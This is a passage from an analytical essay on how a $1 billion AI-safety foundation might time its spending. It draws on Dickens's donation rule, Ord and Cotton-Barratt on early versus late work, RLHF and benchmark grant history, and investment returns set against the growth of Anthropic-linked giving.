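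The AI Futures Project's record is a reason not to rely on any one forecast. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident in them. At that time, the model's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. A foundation that had fixed its spending schedule in August would already need to revise it.

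### Dickens's rule

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) offers a simple rule for avoiding both mistakes. He had put money into a fund for charitable giving and wanted to know how much to donate each year before the singularity, after which he assumes his money will no longer matter.

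If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then. Early donations can have effects that compound, but later ones benefit from better information, and he doesn't know which advantage is larger. Because he doesn't know the date, he makes an equal-spending plan for each possible date and gives each plan a share of the budget equal to that date's probability.

Suppose the singularity is equally likely to be five or ten years away. Dickens would spread half his budget evenly over five years, giving 10% of the total each year, and the other half evenly over ten years, giving 5% each year. He would therefore give 15% of his starting budget in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the last five. In general, if p(t) is the probability that the singularity is t years away, the share of the starting budget to spend in year T is the sum of p(t)/t for every t from T onwards.

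The foundation with $1 billion should use the point of no return as its date. Suppose it thinks this is equally likely to come at the end of 2027, 2029 or 2034, which is one, three or eight years away. A one-in-three chance of the earliest date is higher than Mowshowitz's "unlikely" would suggest, but reasonable for someone who mostly believes the AI Futures Project. Each plan gets $333 million:

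| Year | One-year plan | Three-year plan | Eight-year plan | Total for the year | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $333m | $111m | $42m | $486m | 49% |
| 2028 and 2029, each | – | $111m | $42m | $153m | 15% |
| 2030 to 2034, each | – | – | $42m | $42m | 4% |

If the deadline comes at the end of 2027, the foundation will have $514 million left that can no longer do much good. If it comes at the end of 2029, $208 million will be left.

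Most of the first year's spending comes from the one-year plan, so the amount depends heavily on how likely the foundation thinks that date is. If it lowers the probability to 10% and splits the rest equally between the other two dates, it should spend 31% of the budget in 2027, compared with 69% if it raises the probability to 60%. Two well-informed people could easily disagree that much about the probability.

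### Recalculating every year

Dickens also tried the rule with a full range of possible dates and a median of seven years, using two probability distributions. Under the log-normal distribution, the singularity is as likely to take more than 14 years as less than three and a half. The Pareto distribution gives more weight to very distant dates but needs a minimum, which he set at three years. Both led to giving around 20% of the budget in the first year and less each year after that, with a faster decline under the Pareto distribution. A foundation with $1 billion would therefore spend about $200 million in its first year.

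Dickens's Pareto example, published in May 2026, ruled out a singularity before May 2029. By November, the AI Futures Project thought superhuman AI might well arrive before 2028. Dickens recommends recalculating before each donation, since even a year without a decisive event changes the probabilities.

Suppose the foundation reaches the start of 2028 with influence intact and $514 million left. The remaining dates are two and seven years away. If they still seem equally likely, under the rule it should spend $165 million in 2028, slightly more than the $153 million it had planned. If progress has slowed and the foundation now gives the later date a 75% chance, it should spend $119 million. If progress has sped up and the deadline seems equally likely to be one or three years away, it should spend $343 million. The foundation can't know in 2027 which of these amounts will be right, so it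 shouldn't commit its later spending to a fixed schedule.

### Problems with the rule

Dickens left out investment returns because he usually assumes they are about 5% a year after inflation, which would make little difference. A foundation that expects much higher returns has more reason to wait. He also treats the singularity as a single moment, although money might lose its value gradually.

The rule doesn't account for diminishing returns, either. The $486 million it sets for 2027 could use up all the good opportunities that MacAskill thinks a large donor has in a year. Suppose that doubling the spending in any year always adds the same amount of risk reduction, and that money is equally useful in every year before the deadline. The foundation gets the best expected result by making each year's spending proportional to the chance that the year comes before the deadline. That chance is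 100% for 2027, two in three for 2028 and 2029, and one in three for each year from 2030 to 2034. The best schedule is therefore $250 million in 2027, $167 million in each of the next two years, and $83 million in each of the last five. If returns diminish more slowly, so that risk reduction grows with the square root of spending, the best amount for 2027 rises to $409 million. Both 2027 amounts are below the rule's $486 million because the rule averages separate plans instead of finding the schedule with the best expected result.

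The biggest problem is that Dickens assumes equal yearly spending is best when the date is known. People who favour front-loading and people who favour deferral would both reject this. If the foundation knew the deadline was three years away, firm believers in front-loading would spend nearly everything in the first year, and firm believers in deferral nearly everything in the third.

Their plans can still be averaged in the same way. With deadlines one, three and eight years away, the believer in deferral would spend $333 million in each of 2027, 2029 and 2034, the last years before the deadlines. The believer in front-loading would spend the whole $1 billion in 2027. So even someone who always prefers to wait would spend a third of the budget in the first year, unless they expected to recognise the last year when it came. MacAskill's draft figure of 5% before the end of 2029 would make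 sense only for a foundation that thought an early deadline much less likely, or trusted itself to notice the deadline approaching and spend in time.

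## Separating work that must start early from work that can wait

A yearly spending total doesn't determine what the foundation should buy. The foundation can pay for a month of experiments at short notice, but building a factory or training an experienced negotiator takes years. If it starts on those too late, they may not be ready before the point of no return, however much money it has left.

### Ord's five considerations

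In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the value of early and late work on risks that could permanently ruin humanity's future. He gave one reason to do such work later and four reasons to do some of it sooner.

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, which means that the further away a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take and how to reduce it. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer, then finds that AI was not the biggest risk, that others would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. She couldn't have known this when she started, but she would have achieved more by working later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

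Course setting, which means changing the direction of a whole effort, is better done early because less work is wasted. If a field is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, each year it delays the change adds another class of people with the wrong skills. Similarly, suppose a study of past grants would make a foundation's future grants 2% more effective. The study is worth as much as $20 million in extra grants if the foundation hasn't yet spent any of its $1 billion, but only $10 million once half the money is gone.

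Self-improvement, a lasting gain in skill or capacity that takes little effort to maintain, is also more useful if it starts early. Someone who takes a degree at the beginning of a career has more years to use it. An organisation can improve itself by becoming more efficient, more influential or less likely to collapse.

Growth uses labour now to get more labour later, so it also favours early work. Ord guessed that an extra hour of early movement building could well yield a hundred hours of later work. But he warned that a movement that grows too fast might lose its values or fall apart.

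Ord's last reason to start early is serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Research with many dependent steps also has to start early enough to finish, and beyond some point extra people hardly speed it up. Ord was less sure of this than of his other considerations, because he didn't know how many years' head start such research needs. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

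He concluded that people should build up flexible resources, like money, influence and supporters, and leave most direct research for later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, makes the subject respectable to academics, or gives a movement a shared focus. One reader went further, replying that people attract researchers by doing interesting research, and that those who only talk about it attract others who do the same.

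Ord was writing when most of the risk from AI seemed to lie 25 to 35 years away. In the survey he used, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050. Many forecasters now expect superhuman AI within a few years, which weakens both his case for waiting and his case for starting early. Researchers can now experiment on systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones, so they are less likely to be working on the wrong problem. Skills and movements also have much less time to grow.

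### What one early recruit is worth

If a field doubles every two years because its members recruit and train others, one person who joins to do this field-building will have added two people to the field after two years, four after four years, and 2<sup>*t*/2</sup> after *t* years, counting themselves.

The original recruit could have done research instead. Suppose that this person stays in field-building throughout, and that everyone who joins as a result does research once crunch time starts. The foundation then gains the following number of researchers, in place of the one it gave up:

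| Years until crunch time | People, counting the first recruit | Researchers gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 16 | 15 |

If crunch time is two years away, field-building yields only one researcher, the same number the foundation could have hired directly. If it is less than two years away, hiring directly is better. If crunch time is equally likely to be one, three or eight years away, field-building yields almost six researchers on average, but nearly all of that average comes from the eight-year case.

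The table also assumes that the first recruit causes all the growth. If people are joining because they have read about AI in the news, the field will double anyway, and the recruit still adds only one person. Growth also can't continue forever. Ord expected a movement to level off once it had reached the people easiest to persuade.

In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum featured Ord's essay again and asked whether the community should have spent more of the past decade on growth and less on research. One reader said it should have, because the community still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems. Another linked their answer to a belief that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. These are only a few readers' opinions, but they show how much the value of growth depends on when advanced AI arrives.

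### Aiming at early or late arrival

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that uncertainty about when AI will arrive is a reason to do more direct work early. He pointed out that if it comes late, many people will have had decades to make it safe, including people who have not yet entered the field. If it comes soon, only people already working on the problem, or about to start, can help.

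The total amount of work will therefore be smaller if AI comes soon. Because of diminishing returns, an extra year of work then adds more to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt assumed that when people have little idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of the next unit of work is then proportional to one divided by the total. To compare work aimed at early arrival with work aimed at late arrival, he multiplied three ratios:

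1. How likely early arrival is, compared with late arrival.
2. How relevant today's work will be if AI comes early, compared with how relevant it will be if AI comes late.
3. How much work people will do in total before a late arrival, compared with an early one.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute to estimate the three ratios. The middle values were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though the colleagues thought early arrival much less likely. But individual estimates varied so widely that multiplying the lowest for each ratio gives about 0.1, while multiplying the highest gives about 150.

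In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work today attracts more work later, so that adding 1% to a field now keeps it 1% larger. This weakens the case for work aimed at early arrival, and the argument from the table of recruits. If the field has 1,000 people, one recruit adds 0.1%. Four years later that recruit has become four people, but the field has grown to 4,000, so they still add 0.1%. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns, four people then are worth no more than one person now. In this model, with the colleagues' middle estimates, work aimed at late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models.

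By "soon" he meant within 20 years of 2015, so all three of the foundation's example deadlines count as "soon". The foundation can still use the first model to compare them. Suppose all funders together will have spent $2 billion on safety by the end of 2027 and $20 billion by the end of 2034. If the two deadlines are equally likely, a dollar spent on work that helps only with the 2027 deadline is worth ten times as much as a dollar spent on work that helps only with the 2034 deadline. Even if the 2034 deadline is four times as likely, the dollar aimed at 2027 is worth 2.5 times as much.

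Funders may be reluctant to act on this. Cotton-Barratt noted that people hate looking silly, and that work aimed at an unlikely early date will usually seem a waste afterwards. The argument also assumes that people can finish the work in time, so it doesn't apply to many projects if the deadline is one year away.

### What AI will be worst placed to do later

In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra suggested choosing what to do before crunch time by asking what the AI systems of that period will be worst at compared with people today. Those systems will understand the situation better than we do and think faster, so people working now have an advantage mainly in things that take a lot of calendar time.

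Stockpiles and factories are the clearest case of work that must start early. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a trainer can quickly recognise success, such as writing code that runs. Cotra expects them to be better at writing a plausible plan than at managing the thousands of people and robots needed to carry it out over a year. An AI system might therefore design an excellent mask but be little help in making ten billion of them.

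Suppose a stockpile takes 18 months to build, and the foundation's three deadlines, at the end of 2027, 2029 and 2034, are equally likely. If the foundation starts in January 2027, the stockpile has a two-in-three chance of being ready in time. Waiting until January 2029 halves that chance. Nearsightedness is still a reason to choose carefully, since a vaccine may target the wrong pathogen. Masks work against many pathogens, so they are a safer early purchase.

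The public also takes time to get used to an idea. Cotra's example is a treaty in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and use much of their computing power on the problems it creates. She thinks such an idea takes years to become familiar enough for leaders to consider it in a crisis. AI could later work out terms that suit both sides and ways to enforce them, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, agree to the treaty and ratify it. A foundation can therefore fund public discussion of the idea now and leave most of the drafting until later.

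Trust is slow to build for a similar reason. Before two rival governments rely on an organisation's tests of AI systems, they will want to see how it has behaved in earlier disputes. An organisation needs years to establish that record, even with excellent AI. An organisation with a good reputation is also one of Ord's flexible resources, because it can turn to whichever problem proves most urgent.

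Whether to train staff early depends on the job. Since AI labour may replace many technical researchers, a foundation should favour people who can negotiate, manage large projects or judge whether an AI's research is sound. A short course can help even if crunch time is a year away, but a programme that relies on its graduates to recruit the next class needs more time.

It is harder to judge whether theoretical work must start early or can wait. Cotra notes that a deep theoretical solution may need three or four major insights, each of which depends on the one before. A hundred AI systems could look for the first insight at once, but none could start on the second until one of them had found the first.

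Suppose a solution needs four such insights, and people take six months to find each one, or two years in all. If AI makes each step three times as fast, all four take eight months, which is too long for a six-month crunch time. If researchers have already found the first two, the other two take four months, which is short enough. But if AI makes each step ten times as fast, all four take less than three months, and the early work was unnecessary. In 2025, Cotra considered it plausible that AI would become very good at mathematical research, and it since has. There is therefore less reason to spend early on theory that people can already state as mathematics than on theory whose basic concepts are still vague.

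Experiments on current models are the easiest work to postpone, because later experiments will use models more like the dangerous ones, and AI may run those experiments cheaply. The exceptions are experiments that could change a decision soon. If a result might change what the foundation funds in 2028, the foundation needs that result in 2027.

| Work | When to start | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
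| Stockpiles and factories | Now | Construction and delivery take time, even with good AI advice |
| Public familiarity with treaty ideas | Now | People need years to get used to a new idea |
| Detailed treaty terms | Mostly later | AI can help with drafting, and the terms depend on events |
| Trusted organisations | Now | Trust depends on past conduct |
| Staff for negotiation, management and judging research | Now | AI is likely to be weaker at these jobs, and people need experience |
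| Theory with many dependent steps | First steps now | Later steps can't begin without them, though AI may speed them all up |
| Experiments that could change a decision soon | Now | The decision won't wait for better models |
| Other experiments on current models | Mostly later | Later models will be more relevant, and AI can do more of the work |

Much of the work marked "now" won't help if the deadline is the end of 2027. The 18-month stockpile would arrive too late, and a new organisation would have had little time to earn trust. Cotton-Barratt's argument is a reason to give the early deadline extra weight, but spending for that deadline has to produce results within months. The foundation could expand existing teams, brief officials or pay for urgent experiments. Starting a factory would mostly help if the deadline is later.

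### What early money bought: training from human feedback

Past spending offers a rough check on this sorting. The best-known early success is the research that led to training chatbots on human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train AI on tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Their AI tried actions in a game or a simulated robot body. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behavior and chose the better clip in each pair. A second AI model learned to predict these choices, and the first was trained to act in ways the second predicted people would prefer.

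With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary training on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900, which took less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in one game the AI trained with real human feedback never got past the first level. Training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the American minimum wage. Those figures leave out the salaries of the researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which were probably most of the cost.

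Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015, and his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) describes how it developed. A trial with language models in mid-2017 didn't look good enough to expand. He hoped to have a working version in the first half of 2018, but a larger team led by Geoffrey Irving finished the first such project in 2019. Others then refined the method and put it into OpenAI's products, and ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Each stage built on earlier ones, and Christiano says his early schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. This supports starting technical work early when it has many dependent steps, at least when people do it without much help from AI.

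Christiano still defends the work. He thinks researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice, and some more ambitious proposals use the same technical parts. But in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he also gave a strong argument for having waited. Most of the follow-up ideas didn't work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. Some of these ideas had AI systems debate each other or split problems into parts. He had expected them to give interesting results with a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He wrote that researchers could have waited for others to develop human feedback, which would have happened anyway, and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models. Ord had warned about this kind of nearsightedness, and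 here it affected a project that most people would call a success.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that others would have done it. He argued that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other company focused on AI capabilities that built its own system for training on human feedback was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano replied that people would have found the method, or a cruder one that worked about as well.

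They also disagreed about the harm. Habryka credited human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success, and thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought superhuman AI closer by roughly 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AI by one to four weeks, and thought a chatbot trained on good examples of conversation would have had a similar effect. So even for the most successful early project, informed people disagree about whether starting early made the world safer.

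### What early money bought: tests of AI agents

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy asked researchers to propose benchmarks for AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps. Most existing tests used self-contained questions, games or simple web searches. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks from real professions, the hardest of which would take a human expert several hours, and scores that would rise gradually as AI improved. It hoped that a good test would bring the views of sceptics and worried experts closer together, and give everyone warning before agents became dangerous. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project over six months to two years, and closed the call in July 2024 after spending $25 million.

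Cotra, who ran the call, told 80,000 Hours she was pretty happy with the result, but accepted that a critic could say she had put too much effort into one subject. With less effort on each grant, she might have funded twice as much work across ten subjects. Another $2–3 million went to studies of AI's effects on the world, such as surveys and randomised trials.

Some people thought the grants might speed up AI. The post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objected that at least two of them went to professors who were developing agents. One of these was a $1,045,620 grant to Princeton for a test of software engineering. Open Philanthropy had considered this risk before it opened the call for proposals, and decided that the benefits were larger.

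About a fifth of the $25 million went to two tests of hacking skill. New York University received $2,077,350, according to Open Philanthropy's *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Stanford received $2,937,000 in July 2024 for a project led by the computer scientist Percy Liang, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024). A month later Liang's group released *Cybench* (2024), a set of hacking challenges taken from competitions. The dates are so close that the grant may have paid for little of the work on this first version.

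Later models soon made Cybench obsolete as a measure of the best AI, even though its hardest challenges had taken teams of human experts almost 25 hours. According to AI World, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 17% of the challenges. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, solved all of them at the first attempt. Cybench can't measure further improvement once every new model gets full marks.

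Cybench was still useful for a time. Scores rose through the 60s, 70s and 90s over several releases, so anyone following them could see that AI was quickly getting better at hacking. *BountyBench* (2025) reports that many evaluators adopted Cybench. It also introduced a harder test that uses real software and scores agents partly by the dollar value of the flaws they find or fix. In *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* (2025), Open Philanthropy also announced a second funding call, offering grants of up to $5 million for more demanding tests.

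Cybench became obsolete less than two years after its release, which is a reason for the foundation to buy tests in small instalments. A two-year project that starts in 2027 could produce a test that the best models already pass when it comes out. A test that takes four months to build is more likely to influence a decision, even if its useful life is short.

### Why the record cannot show what waiting would have bought

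To judge whether these projects were worth funding early, we would need to know what the same money would have achieved later, and nobody tested that. For human feedback, the answer depends on who else would have developed it and how soon. Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about this after ChatGPT came out. The people who worked on it might also have done something better in another field.

These cases aren't a fair sample of early spending either. People remember human feedback because it became part of products that millions use. A funder choosing among unproven ideas in 2015 would also have paid for many that produced nothing useful. The comparison should include the cost of those ideas and whatever the money would have earned as an investment.

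The benchmark grants seem easier to delay. If Open Philanthropy had kept its $25 million until 2026, researchers could have built harder tests with help from much better AI. They could also have recovered part of the trend by running the tests on older models that were still available. But nobody would have had scores in 2024 or 2025, so the loss from waiting depends on what companies and governments did differently because of those scores.

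## Comparing investment returns with the growth of other donors' giving

Saving money to spend as superhuman AI arrives makes sense only if the money grows faster than the value of each extra dollar falls. A foundation that invests $1 billion may end up with several billion. But if other donors to AI safety have also become richer, they will already have paid for the best projects, so each extra dollar will do less.

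Founders Pledge's formula for the value of waiting also works here with small changes:

value of waiting = growth of the money × marginal value later, relative to now × chance that money can still help

If the money triples while the marginal value of a dollar halves, and there is a 60% chance that the point of no return hasn't passed, a dollar held back does 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much good as a dollar given now.

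### The case for a tenfold return

On Forethought's podcast in July 2026, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson set out the case for waiting. They argued that a donor who takes superhuman AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the money invested, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in superhuman AI. At the low end of that range, the foundation's $1 billion would become $10 billion.

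They also argued that the money would still be useful after human-level AI arrives, so donors shouldn't treat its arrival as a hard deadline for spending. They expect that once AI can do the work of staff, charities will be able to grow faster than they can hire people. They also expect prices to shift as intellectual work becomes cheap, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions may find what the podcast's summary calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed how donors might spend money even after superhuman AI exists. So this case works only if the first number in the formula is very large and the other two don't fall far.

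MacAskill and Davidson raised several problems with it themselves. New money might crowd out donors who had waited, overspending might attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities. MacAskill also worried that learning to give away huge sums well might take a series of real-world lessons that no amount of AI labour could speed up. In that case, a foundation that had saved nearly all its money would have $10 billion but know little about how to spend it well.

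### Whether AI shares can rise that fast

An investment has to return about 115% a year to grow tenfold in three years, and about 364% a year to grow a hundredfold. Michael Dickens usually assumes 5% a year after inflation, which would turn $1 billion into $1.16 billion in three years. The size of the companies is another reason to doubt that investments will grow so much. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its share price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). It would be worth $15 trillion after a tenfold rise and $150 trillion after a hundredfold rise, which is more than the world produces in a year. Smaller companies have more room to grow, but the foundation would have to pick the right ones.

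Some investors have earned returns like these. Someone who bought shares in the chip designer Nvidia in January 2021, and borrowed an equal amount to buy more, would have made about 120% a year until autumn 2025, or roughly 40 times the original stake. But people choose Nvidia as an example because they already know how well it did. Its past gains are weak evidence about the next three years, since the current share price already reflects them.

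Outsiders may also be unable to invest until after the biggest gains. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the price from the latest private funding round to value the seven founders' 1.69 billion shares at $99.3 billion in October, or about $59 a share. Less than a month later, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, so existing shareholders had gained 41% before most other people could buy.

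Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, give another way to check what investors expect. Anyone who expects to be much richer in a few years has little reason to save now, and neither does anyone who expects AI to kill them. If many people believed either of these things, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. In a standard economic model, the real rate is roughly the sum of three things:

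- people's impatience
- the yearly chance of dying
- the growth rate of incomes, multiplied by a number (often taken as about 1) for how quickly extra income loses its value to people

With 1% for impatience, a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe and 30% growth, the real interest rate would be about 41%. No major government pays close to that on its bonds, so most investors either don't expect superhuman AI soon or aren't investing as if they do.

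This fits MacAskill and Davidson's claim that the market has underestimated AI, but it also fits the view that MacAskill and Davidson have overestimated it. A reader of Manifund's reply to MacAskill objected that if such returns were easy to get, everyone in a position to follow his advice should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street instead. Still, even people who forecast AI full time were surprised by its progress in 2026, so investors may be underestimating it too. If they are, shareholders won't necessarily get rich when investors change their minds. Higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits, rivals can undercut each other, and governments can tax AI companies or take them over.

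AI shares fell in autumn 2026, just as the AI Futures Project was moving its forecasts earlier. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026). Investors had hoped that Anthropic's listing would help (*Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade*, Reuters, 2026), but the company's shares fell along with other AI shares the day after they began trading (*Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, Almazora, 2026).

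Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19. On December 4 they rose 11% to close at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). They must have closed on December 3 at just under the $83 at which the company first sold them. Someone who bought at the opening price had lost about a quarter of their money by that close.

Two bad months don't disprove a three-year forecast, but they matter to a foundation that has to pay for something on a particular date. If it had borrowed to buy chip shares, as the investor in the Nvidia example did, a 25% fall in their price would have cost it about half its own money.

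### How new money reduces the value of a dollar

Before Anthropic's listing, people who follow safety funding estimated that donors had $40 billion to $100 billion available for AI safety, mostly from Anthropic. Safety non-profits were spending about $1 billion a year. If donors spend a tenth of the higher figure each year, yearly spending will rise about tenfold.

A reasonable guess is that each doubling of yearly spending halves the marginal value of a dollar. If spending rises from $1 billion to $10 billion a year, the next dollar does a tenth as much good. The foundation's money would then have to grow tenfold just to do as much good as it could have done at the start, so a return at the low end of MacAskill and Davidson's range would leave it no better off.

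Something like this has already happened in American AI policy. In 2025, people worried about AI safety spent roughly $10 million trying to influence it. Canelakes reports that in 2026 Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. If the earlier spending continued, the total grew fivefold in about a year, and a donor who had waited would have needed a fivefold return to break even.

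The halving rule may be too harsh here. People in the AI industry had announced plans to spend more than $100 million against regulation, and a safety donor's dollar may matter more when opponents are spending heavily. But many opponents of regulation also own AI shares, so a boom would enrich them as well as safety donors and may not give safety donors more influence.

These calculations leave out what the foundation would learn by waiting. Suppose it would need $1.70 next year to do as much for its favourite project as $1 would do now. If it were sure to have the same favourite next year, it should wait only for a return above 70%. But it may discover a better project, and it could give the money it has kept to that project instead. If this flexibility makes $1.40 next year as good as $1 now, the necessary return falls to 40%, which is still eight times the return Dickens assumes.

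### Owning the same shares as other donors

A high average return can be misleading if the foundation's investments do well only when other donors' do too. Most of the new money for AI safety is in AI shares, so other donors' giving will tend to rise and fall with the price of those shares.

Suppose AI shares are equally likely to rise tenfold or to halve, and other donors' yearly spending changes by the same factor. A third option for the foundation is a steady fund that grows by 16% in total in either case. Under the halving rule, the value of $1 in each case is:

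| What the foundation does with $1 | AI shares rise tenfold | AI shares halve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds AI shares | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Holds the steady fund | 1.16 × 0.1 = 0.12 | 1.16 × 2 = 2.32 | 1.22 |

The AI shares return 425% on average, but holding them is no better than giving now, because they leave the foundation with plenty of money only when extra spending achieves little. The steady fund does better because the foundation still has money when other donors have run short. Some people therefore advise shareholders in AI companies to sell now, give away most of what they plan to donate, and diversify much of the rest.

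AI shares also have the advantage that they are likely to do best when AI is advancing fastest and the danger is greatest. If risk reduction is three times as important when the shares rise tenfold, the steady fund's average is only about 1.3, compared with 2 for the other two options. However, fast progress also leaves less time to spend the money, so donors with AI shares could be richest just before the point of no return. The table does not include this effect.

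### When Anthropic's shareholders can give

Anthropic's listing put a market price on a large amount of promised money, but most of the people who promised it can't sell their shares yet. These are the main commitments, valued at the closing price on December 4:

| Source of money | Value | When it could start to move | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $78bn | No timetable | The company has already put in the shares |
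| Staff pledges and the company's match | $74bn | By mid-May 2027 for most staff | Staff have pledged shares, but the total is an estimate |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $124bn | Some around mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November | The founders can change their minds |

The fund's value comes from its 846.8 million shares. Canelakes cites the news site TechCrunch for the staff estimate. About half of the staff take part in the donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving staff pledge and one for each share that newer staff pledge.

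Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling, though this could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders must wait up to 365 days to sell most of their shares. Even then, the money may not reach charities quickly, because some staff use donor-advised funds, which hold money set aside for charity but have no minimum they must give away each year.

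The founders' $124 billion is the least certain part. Anthropic's filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. But they have one less reason to delay than many company founders, because they can give away shares without losing control. Sataua explains that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is used.

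MacAskill told *The Sunday Times* that the money would come "in a staggered way over the next year", according to the blogger nescio13 (2026) in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*.

Until then, donors who can give immediately have an advantage. Before the listing, a common guess was that safety giving would reach about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's staff could sell, partly because other funders, such as Coefficient Giving, would speed up in anticipation. According to Pollard, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot because it wanted to spend faster. If yearly giving doubles by next summer, a dollar given in January 2027 does about twice as much good as one given that summer.

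The foundation's own spending can also reduce how much good each additional dollar does. Under Dickens's rule with the three example deadlines, it would spend $486 million in 2027. If it added this to the $1 billion a year that others spend, its last dollar would do about two-thirds as much good as its first. That is still more than half, so it should spend most of the year's money before the summer if it can find enough good projects.

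The case for speed is strongest if the point of no return comes at the end of 2027. The founders might then have only six weeks to sell most of their shares and spend the money.

### How much of the money will go to safety

Much of the promised money will probably go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that its fund might make large donations to traditional charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example is helping workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic's staff may give to global health or animal welfare. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the founders' pledge in January, his main concern was that AI would concentrate wealth in too few hands.

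The company's recent commitments give some idea of its priorities. Canelakes lists $200 million for AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a programme that places early-career workers at non-profits, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the $40 million for Public First Action. Only the last, 9% of the total, is clearly about making AI safer. The founders and staff may choose differently, so this is only a rough guide.

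Rich people can also be slow to give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to giving of all kinds. The following table adds different fractions of that money to the $1 billion a year that now goes to AI safety. The last two columns give the value of $1 held in AI shares for three years if both the shares and the new giving that comes from them rise tenfold. A value above 1 favours waiting.

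| Share of new giving that goes to safety | Yearly safety spending at present share prices | Growth needed to break even in three years | Value if each doubling halves marginal value | Value if each doubling cuts it by about 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.9bn | 2.9 times (42% a year) | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 10% | $4.7bn | 4.7 times (68% a year) | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 25% | $10.3bn | 10.3 times (117% a year) | 0.1 | 1.0 |

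The third column uses the halving rule and assumes that AI share prices stay flat while the foundation earns its return on other investments. Even if only 5% of the new money goes to safety, the foundation needs to earn 42% a year.

Under the halving rule, even a tenfold rise in AI shares doesn't make waiting worthwhile, because it multiplies other donors' money too. But if each doubling of spending cuts marginal value by only about 30%, waiting is better in the first two rows and roughly equal to spending now in the third. MacAskill's position therefore depends heavily on donors being able to spend far more before they run out of good things to buy, and cheap AI labour could make that possible.

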